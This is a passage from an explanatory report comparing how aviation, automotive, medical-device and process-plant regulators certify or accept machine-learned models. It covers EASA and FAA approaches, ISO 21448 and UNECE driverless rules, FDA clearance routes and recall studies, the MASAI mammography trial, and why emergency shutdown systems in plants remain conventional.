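| Verification | Traceable data and training; separate checks of the trained and the installed model | Evidence that the installed model meets requirements written for these properties |

The evidence is still hard to obtain under either list. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on American research that ended in 2024, says it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

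### Learned functions close to certification

The best-documented case is a small function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the recommendation. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how Collins can show that the function's neural network complies with the regulations. Kyle Ford of Collins says in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that the company worked with the FAA for more than a year and chose a modest function to test the certification process.

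The approval covers a method of showing compliance. It does not authorise installation of the equipment or mean that any airline uses it. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project proof that learned algorithms "can be certified under existing processes", a stronger claim than the one in the issue paper. Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins.

The function is also unusually easy to check. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing, so engineers can presumably run that algorithm on as many test inputs as they like and compare the answers. Nobody has such an algorithm for recognising a runway in a photograph, so success with the altitude function is little evidence that a camera-based network would succeed too.

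Daedalean's network for runway landings would be a harder test. The company obtained an issue paper from the FAA and a similar document from EASA in 2022, but in 2025 it still listed certification of a specific application as a future step. EASA was also considering several other applications, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 account of its recent work lists guidance, research and rulemaking but no approved product, though a policy paper might not mention an approval. No authority appears to have publicly confirmed certifying a learned function at level A, B or C.

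Companies are planning more ambitious uses. At the panel Evans reported on, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, said the company's automated flight system uses learned models for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and conventional methods for everything else. He expects "guardrails" of hardware and software to detect a failing model and put the aircraft into a safe mode.

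### Cars that fail without a fault

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in cars, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It does not cover failures that happen while every component works as designed. For example, a pedestrian detector can miss someone against a low sun. Car engineers have a separate standard for these failures.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers following the standard look for a weakness in the function and a condition that triggers it. If a camera loses contrast in glare, for example, the low sun is the triggering condition. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to manage by itself.

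The team divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. It tries to make the known hazardous scenarios safer by changing the design or restricting where the function operates. Then it searches for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation, track tests and driving, and keeps watching for them after release.

The search can never rule out undiscovered hazardous scenarios. If a car drives a million miles without meeting a new one, such scenarios could still occur as often as once every 330,000 miles, at 95% confidence. The standard requires the manufacturer to set and justify an acceptable level of risk but does not specify a figure.

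ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to learned models. It calls for safety requirements for the model, an analysis of how its errors could cause harm, tests against those requirements, and an assurance argument linking the evidence. It treats a data set almost as a product, which engineers specify, design, collect, verify and maintain. For example, a team would have to specify how much darkness its training images need and check that they contain it, guidance that the Swedish interviewees lacked.

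ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard needs. Like EASA's paper, it describes the kinds of evidence to collect but does not specify how much is enough. Unlike EASA, it does not exclude the highest integrity levels, so an engineer may try to justify a learned component at ASIL D. That argument will probably depend on safeguards.

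### The new United Nations rules

Most countries outside North America require an authority or its agents to approve a new type of vehicle before sale. Many base their requirements on rules from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. On 24 June 2026 that forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes the rules as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches.

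The forum adopted two texts because its members have different legal systems. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can adopt through their own lawmaking. Neither takes effect everywhere at once. Countries normally have at least six months to object to a regulation of the first kind, so this one is unlikely to be in force before early 2027.

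Both are based on a safety case. The manufacturer must show that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the global text also requires a safety management system; tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads; and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

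These duties apply to the whole driving system, so a manufacturer can use radar to compensate for a weak camera model. The "unreasonable risk" standard requires far more judgement than a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules, but in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati warned against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

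National authorities had already approved narrower systems. Germany approved a Mercedes system in December 2021 under an earlier UN regulation. The system could drive by itself in slow motorway traffic, with a driver ready to take over. The European Union added rules for fully driverless vehicles in 2022, but at first limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark for driverless cars, and the government planned to bring it fully into force in 2027.

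### American self-certification

American federal law does not require new cars to be approved. Since 1966, manufacturers have certified their own vehicles against federal safety standards for brakes, lights, crash protection and the like. None of them covers how well a driverless system drives. A conventional car with driverless software added can therefore meet them all, although some states, including California, require a company to get a permit before running it without a driver.

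The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after vehicles are in use. It collects crash reports from companies that run automated vehicles, investigates possible defects and can order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety.

In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that was letting children off. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, and in December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. By then the Austin school district had counted around 20 similar violations, some of them after Waymo had already tried to correct the problem.

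The method had advantages for this kind of failure. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, the authority intervened before a child was hurt, and Waymo could change the software in every car without bringing any of them to a garage. But children were exposed to the fault before the authority acted. The fault also concerned a simple, well-known rule, so an assessor checking a list of ordinary road situations might have caught it before release. It is unclear from the public account whether a learned model misread the buses or other software made a poor decision.

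### Why the two fields differ

Technical worries alone do not decide what authorities accept. Driverless cars, which use learned models to recognise pedestrians on open streets, carry passengers every day. A learned model that recommends an aircraft's altitude takes a few numbers as input and has little effect if it goes wrong, yet it has only an agreed method of compliance.

Law explains much of the difference between these authorities. Europe requires approval before a car is sold, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, even though both face the same technical problems with the same kinds of car. American manufacturers had been doing this for decades before anyone proposed a neural network for driving, so the arrangement does not reflect any judgement about learned models. Both aviation authorities require prior approval, as they do for all aircraft equipment.

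The limit on how critical a learned function can be is harder to attribute to law. EASA starts with general rules and the FAA with individual projects, but both begin with low-criticality functions. An international committee that includes manufacturers could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. Manufacturers would profit from a higher limit, so the committee's failure to agree on one suggests that the missing evidence is a real obstacle.

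Some technical differences also make learned models easier to accept in cars than in aircraft. A car can usually stop if its software fails, evidence accumulates faster for cars, and the safety record a model has to match is less demanding. A learned model that substantially improved road safety could still be much too unreliable for an aircraft's most critical functions.

Cost and competition seem to have the same effect, though the evidence for this is weaker. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate European and American certification could make learned functions too expensive to develop. An avionics company can usually sell the conventional version instead, as Collins could with its altitude algorithm. A driverless-taxi company has no conventional product to sell, and each month of delay gives its rivals more time to gather data and customers.

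Aviation and road-vehicle authorities may come to differ most in how they treat updates. Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet within days, although each new version weakens the evidence from earlier driving. An aircraft manufacturer must freeze its model and justify every change. Durand hopes regulators will find a way to approve periodic updates without repeating the full certification, but acknowledges that industry and regulators have yet to define one. Until they do, a known fault in an aircraft's model could take much longer to correct than the same fault in a car's.

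## What medical regulators and process plants accept

American makers of medical devices already have a way to update a learned model without repeating its certification, but aircraft makers still lack one. Device makers can also sell far more products that contain learned models. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 medical devices that use artificial intelligence. Chemical plants and refineries also use learned models, but rarely in the system that shuts the plant down in an emergency.

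### Routes to the American market

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, breaks the list down by the route each device took.

| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market |
| De Novo | 40 | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk is reasonably safe and effective |
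| Premarket approval | 21 | A high-risk device is safe and effective, with clinical evidence |

A 510(k) application compares a new device with an older one and does not normally need a new clinical trial. The older device may have reached the market by the same route, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product that nobody tested in a trial. Congress created this route in 1976, and it is also the usual route for conventional devices, so the figures do not reflect special leniency towards learned models.

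About three-quarters of the devices (1,230) are for radiology, where hospitals already take images by set procedures and store them digitally. None uses generative AI, according to Mesko. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) explains that the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for terms related to AI. The list is therefore incomplete, since a device whose summary doesn't use those terms may be missing.

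### Clinical evidence behind the devices

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviews the FDA's public records for the 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. It found clinical performance studies for 505 devices. For another 218, the manufacturer stated there was no such study, and for 180 the records gave no information.

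Of the 505 studies, 193 looked back at existing cases, 41 followed new patients without randomising them, and 12 were randomised trials. The records did not give the design of the other 259. Only 145 studies reported results by sex and 117 by age. A hospital relying on these records would often be unable to tell whether a model's data had the same kind of imbalance as DeepMind's kidney data, most of which came from men.

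The FDA's published summaries leave out most of what a manufacturer submits, so a study's absence from a summary doesn't prove that the agency had no clinical evidence. But a hospital choosing between two products usually has to rely on what the FDA publishes.

Evidence that devices help patients is much rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study. Three devices had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

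These counts are probably too low. Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective or randomised studies among fewer devices, so either researchers left some trials unregistered or Lunde's search must have missed them. Not every device needs an outcome trial. If software only outlines an organ so that a radiologist can measure it faster, comparing its outlines with hand-drawn ones may be enough. A model that sets the order in which a doctor sees patients needs stronger evidence, because its mistakes can delay treatment.

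### Recalls and missing validation

If inadequate testing lets faulty devices through, we would expect manufacturers to recall untested devices more often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

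Lee, Kramer and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, clearance period and type of manufacturer. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from private companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. Larger companies may also sell more units and so receive more complaints, in which case recalls partly measure how widely people use a device.

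*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the link with validation is weaker. It used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap shrank once the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

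Ren and colleagues estimate that the risk of recall was 1.39 times as high for devices whose records did not say whether a study had taken place, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so it includes no difference. Hardware was a stronger predictor, and products that included it were about 4.5 times as likely to be recalled. A manufacturer may recall a scanner because of a mechanical fault that has nothing to do with its learned model. If scanner makers also publish fewer clinical studies, missing studies and recalls would go together even if neither caused the other.

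A recall also depends on somebody noticing a problem. If a pneumonia detector relies on recognising the hospital and misses patients at a new one, there is no visible fault, and the doctors may never connect the missed cases. The low overall recall rate is therefore weak evidence that the models work.

### A trial that did not open the model

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening supported by a commercial learned model. The model scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

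Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one due. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

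AusDoc reports this as a 12% reduction, but the rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 cancers. Allowing for chance, the true effect could range from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that screening with the model was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the model also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and that screening with it detected 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, so earlier detection is not always a benefit.

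Nobody had to explain which image features the model used, because any cancers it led the radiologists to miss would have appeared in the count. The result also did not depend on the labels in the model's training data. That kind of dependence misled buyers of the first Epic sepsis alarm.

The trial supports using one model in one way in one national screening programme. It would not justify removing the remaining radiologist, for example. The researchers also had to wait up to two years for interval cancers to appear, and a manufacturer can update its software several times in that period.

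### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application to the FDA. The plan describes the updates the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how it will assess their effects on safety. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new submission.

Suppose a company sells a pneumonia detector and expects hospitals to buy new X-ray machines. Its plan could allow retraining on images from those machines if the new version still detects at least 90% of pneumonia cases in a sealed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company can send a version that passes straight to hospitals, but it has to submit a new application if it wants the software to detect lung cancer as well.

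The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had an authorised plan.

These plans make it easier to correct drift, but someone still has to notice that the model is getting worse, and the test set has to include recent patients. A set of images from 2024 would not reveal a problem with a machine introduced in 2027. Comparing every update with the original version on the same current cases keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed. If each version is instead allowed to be two percentage points less accurate than the one before, the fifth update could be ten points worse than the model the FDA examined.

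In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty when approving generative AI devices in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Such a policy would resemble approving a product on its record, but patients would be exposed to the devices while that record was still short.

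### The European rules

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For most diagnostic software, the manufacturer must submit its evidence to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Europe has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's, as Windecker and colleagues note, so nobody can produce comparable counts.

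The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements for learned models that it treats as high-risk. A model is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment. Its manufacturer must manage the quality of its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. These requirements address several of the same concerns as EASA's learning assurance, but in less technical detail.

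Medical device makers had asked for a single set of rules. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to exempt some industrial AI but kept medical devices under the high-risk requirements, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The amended law came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for meeting those requirements for AI in products covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices. Until then, manufacturers still have to comply with the device rules.

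DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal from the European Commission's health department to take medical devices out of the high-risk category altogether, unless the Commission later puts them back.

### Three uses in a process plant

Whether a process plant accepts a learned model depends mostly on what the model can do to the plant.

| Use | Example | If the model is wrong | How common |
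|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and monitoring | Estimating a concentration, or warning that a pump is wearing out | An operator may make a bad decision, but the control and shutdown systems keep working | Widespread |
| Control for efficiency | Adjusting a distillation column to save energy | The plant may lose product and place more demands on its interlocks | Uncommon |
| Safety instrumented system | Closing an inlet valve before a vessel bursts | The last automatic protection may fail | Very rare |

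A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a controller and devices such as shutdown valves. Engineers keep it separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day, and IEC 61511, the process industry's functional-safety standard, governs its design. The learned controller that ENEOS Materials adopted for its distillation column belongs in the second row of the table because it can change how the column runs but does not replace the interlocks.

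Under IEC 61511, a company can also normally claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from a plant's ordinary control system, however well the controller performs. This makes learned control easier to accept, because nobody has to show that the controller is as reliable as a shutdown system.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, contains the table that Braband and Schäbe cite. The table marks artificial intelligence as not recommended for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. At SIL 1, the 2010 edition makes no recommendation either way. In fault correction, software recognises a fault and works out a response while the system is running.

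A team may still use a technique marked "not recommended" if it explains why and its assessor agrees. Read literally, the entry also does not cover every learned model. It would not apply to a virtual sensor that estimates pressure for an ordinary 80-bar rule, because the sensor measures something and does not correct a fault. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, treats the entry more broadly, as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1.

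The narrower reading would not help a developer much, because the rest of IEC 61508 still applies. A team would still need a specification, tests and a record linking the tests to the specification. These are hard to produce for a learned model, for the reasons Delseny and colleagues give.

### Newer guidance for engineers

The entry predates most modern uses of neural networks. ISO and IEC addressed them in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI-controlled machine, and AI used as a tool to design safety functions. An AI efficiency controller behind an interlock is an example of the second.

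The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with current safety standards and the second with extra measures. For the third, nobody has yet identified measures that would be enough. A small decision tree could fall into the first class, while a large neural network that processes camera images would usually fall into the second or third. The report gives only guidance, so following it does not make a product compliant with IEC 61508.

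ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to replace the current report. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification keeps the report's scope and includes specific details on machine learning. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026. The next edition of IEC 61508 is also unfinished. Engineers planning a shutdown system today therefore have to work with the table in the 2010 edition and guidance that does not bind their assessor.

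Japan has produced more practical advice for plants. In November 2020, three government bodies responsible for industry, labour and fire safety published the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety*, which they revised in March 2021. Under the guidelines, a team turns the plant's needs into measurable requirements for the model, then checks the data, training and maintenance. For a model that inspects pipes, the need might be to catch dangerous corrosion, and the requirement would be a maximum miss rate.

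The guidelines were written to encourage the use of learned models in plants, but their worked examples concentrate on advice, monitoring and efficiency. These include estimating pipe wall thickness, inspecting pipes from photographs, detecting early signs of abnormal operation and optimising production. None of the examples is an emergency shutdown function.

### Why shutdown systems remain conventional

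The logic in a shutdown system is usually short. The 80-bar rule for the pressure vessel specifies what the system has to do, and an engineer can check it completely. A learned model would have to approximate a rule the team already knows.

Better logic would also add little, because most of the remaining risk often comes from the hardware. Suppose a shutdown valve develops a hidden fault once in a million hours on average, and the plant tests it once a year. A fault will on average go unnoticed for half a year, so the probability that the valve fails when needed is about

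λτ / 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

where λ is the rate of hidden faults and τ the time between tests in hours. If the gauges and controller add 0.0003, the whole function fails about once in 210 demands. That is within the range for SIL 2, which runs from one failure in 100 demands to one in 1,000. Replacing the gauges and controller with a perfect learned model would improve this only to one failure in about 230. Testing the valve twice a year would improve it to about one in 400.

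A plant operator would also struggle to collect enough evidence. If a company has 100 similar vessels and each needs its shutdown system once every ten years, the company has ten real demands a year. The table shows how long the company would take to demonstrate the minimum performance for each level at 95% confidence, if the model never failed.

| Integrity level | Must fail less often than | Successful demands needed | Time for 100 vessels |
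|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 3 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 years |

Operating experience could support a learned function at SIL 1, but collecting enough of it for higher levels would take too long. Simulated demands would be much faster to collect, but they are only as reliable as the simulator. Engineers do not face this problem with a pressure gauge, because they can apply 80 bar to it in a workshop and see whether it responds.

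Models that advise operators or improve efficiency face fewer of these obstacles. They operate mostly in conditions for which plants have plenty of data, and a company can measure within weeks whether they save energy. When conditions become unusual, the operator can ignore the advice or switch back to conventional control.

### Clinicians and interlocks

In most medical uses, a clinician can catch a model's error before it harms the patient. In a plant, an interlock does the equivalent job. Medical exceptions include LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the eye for disease caused by diabetes and which IntuitionLabs describes as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.

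The interlock is easier to rely on than a clinician because engineers test it regularly and estimate how often it will fail. Clinicians can recognise a far wider range of mistakes, but the experiments with radiologists showed that wrong advice makes them more likely to be wrong themselves. A hospital seldom knows how often its staff catch the model's errors.

In the United States, a medical device that uses a learned model can reach hospitals without a published clinical study, while an engineer would struggle to get a learned model accepted in a SIL 2 shutdown function. This is partly because a medical device usually harms one patient at a time, whereas a burst vessel can kill many people at once. Under the 510(k) route, the FDA also judges a new device mainly against an older one.

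The clearest cases of acceptance without enough evidence are models that influence urgent treatment but have no published test at outside hospitals. The first Epic sepsis alarm was widely used before independent researchers discovered how many patients it missed. A lack of outcome trials is much less worrying for software that saves a radiologist a few minutes of measuring.

Caution can also delay examinations if a screening programme has too few radiologists and requires two readers for every mammogram. MASAI found that one reader and a model were not substantially worse for most women, but the programme would still have good reason to test the model on its own patients and machines first.

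Keeping learned models out of a plant's shutdown logic probably does little harm where a gauge can measure the danger. It may do more harm where conventional instruments respond late or not at all. For example, a camera using a learned model could detect a gas cloud before the wind carries it to a conventional detector. An engineer could connect the camera so that it can trigger a shutdown but cannot stop the existing instruments from triggering one. False alarms from the camera would still interrupt production and add risky restarts, so the plant's operators would have to count them before deciding whether the earlier warning was worthwhile.
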